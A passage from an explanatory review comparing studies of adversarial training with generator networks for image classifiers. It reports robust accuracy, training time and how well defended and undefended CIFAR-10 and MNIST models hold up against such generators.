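| Jiang and colleagues | Generator given the image | 94.5% | 0.01% |
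| Jiang and colleagues | Generator given image and gradient | 85.8% | 51.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | The same, applied twice | 85.4% | 54.3% |

The two studies report sharply different results for generators that receive only the image. Part of the gap may come from their different classifiers and from the penalty Wang and Yu added to stabilise training. But Wang and Yu's result was also fragile. When they repeated the training with four other generators, two of them image-based, accuracy under attack was 33.4% to 37.7%, below their figure for ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST, their method also did worse than ordinary adversarial training, with 87.1% against 92.9%.

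Jiang and colleagues' failure is easier to understand because an image-only generator can adapt to changes in the classifier only through updates to its own weights. The classifier may therefore learn to resist the generator's current patterns while remaining vulnerable to others. A generator that receives the gradient gets up-to-date information about the classifier for every image. This requires an extra backward pass, but training was still faster than ordinary adversarial training. One pass through the data took 618 seconds with the gradient-fed generator and 805 seconds when the generator was applied twice, compared with 1,311 seconds for projected gradient descent.

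The attacker in these tests knew the classifier's weights. Lengthening the attack to 100 steps lowered the accuracy of the two gradient-fed versions to 47.7% and 52.1%, so part of their apparent robustness came from stopping the attack early.

### Generators against hardened classifiers

Adversarial training is very effective against generators trained on a different, undefended model. Wang and Yu trained an image-based generator against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and cut its accuracy from 91.6% to 6.1%. The same generator cut the accuracy of a second ordinary classifier to 14.7%. But the accuracy of a classifier trained on projected gradient descent examples fell only from 75.7% to 75.5%, and that of a classifier trained jointly with a generator fell from 89.2% to 86.6%.

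The protection is much weaker if the generator can train against the defended model. Jiang and colleagues attacked their two best classifiers with the generators that had trained alongside them, and accuracy fell to 49.7% and 52.7%, close to the result of 100 steps of projected gradient descent. These generators also received the classifier's gradient for every image, so they needed more computation and depended more on the target than an ATN does.

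In the February 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, adversarial training was likewise about equally effective against all seven untargeted generators. HGD, a defence that tries to remove the perturbation before classification, stopped almost all of the weakest generator's attacks but hardly any of the strongest generator's.
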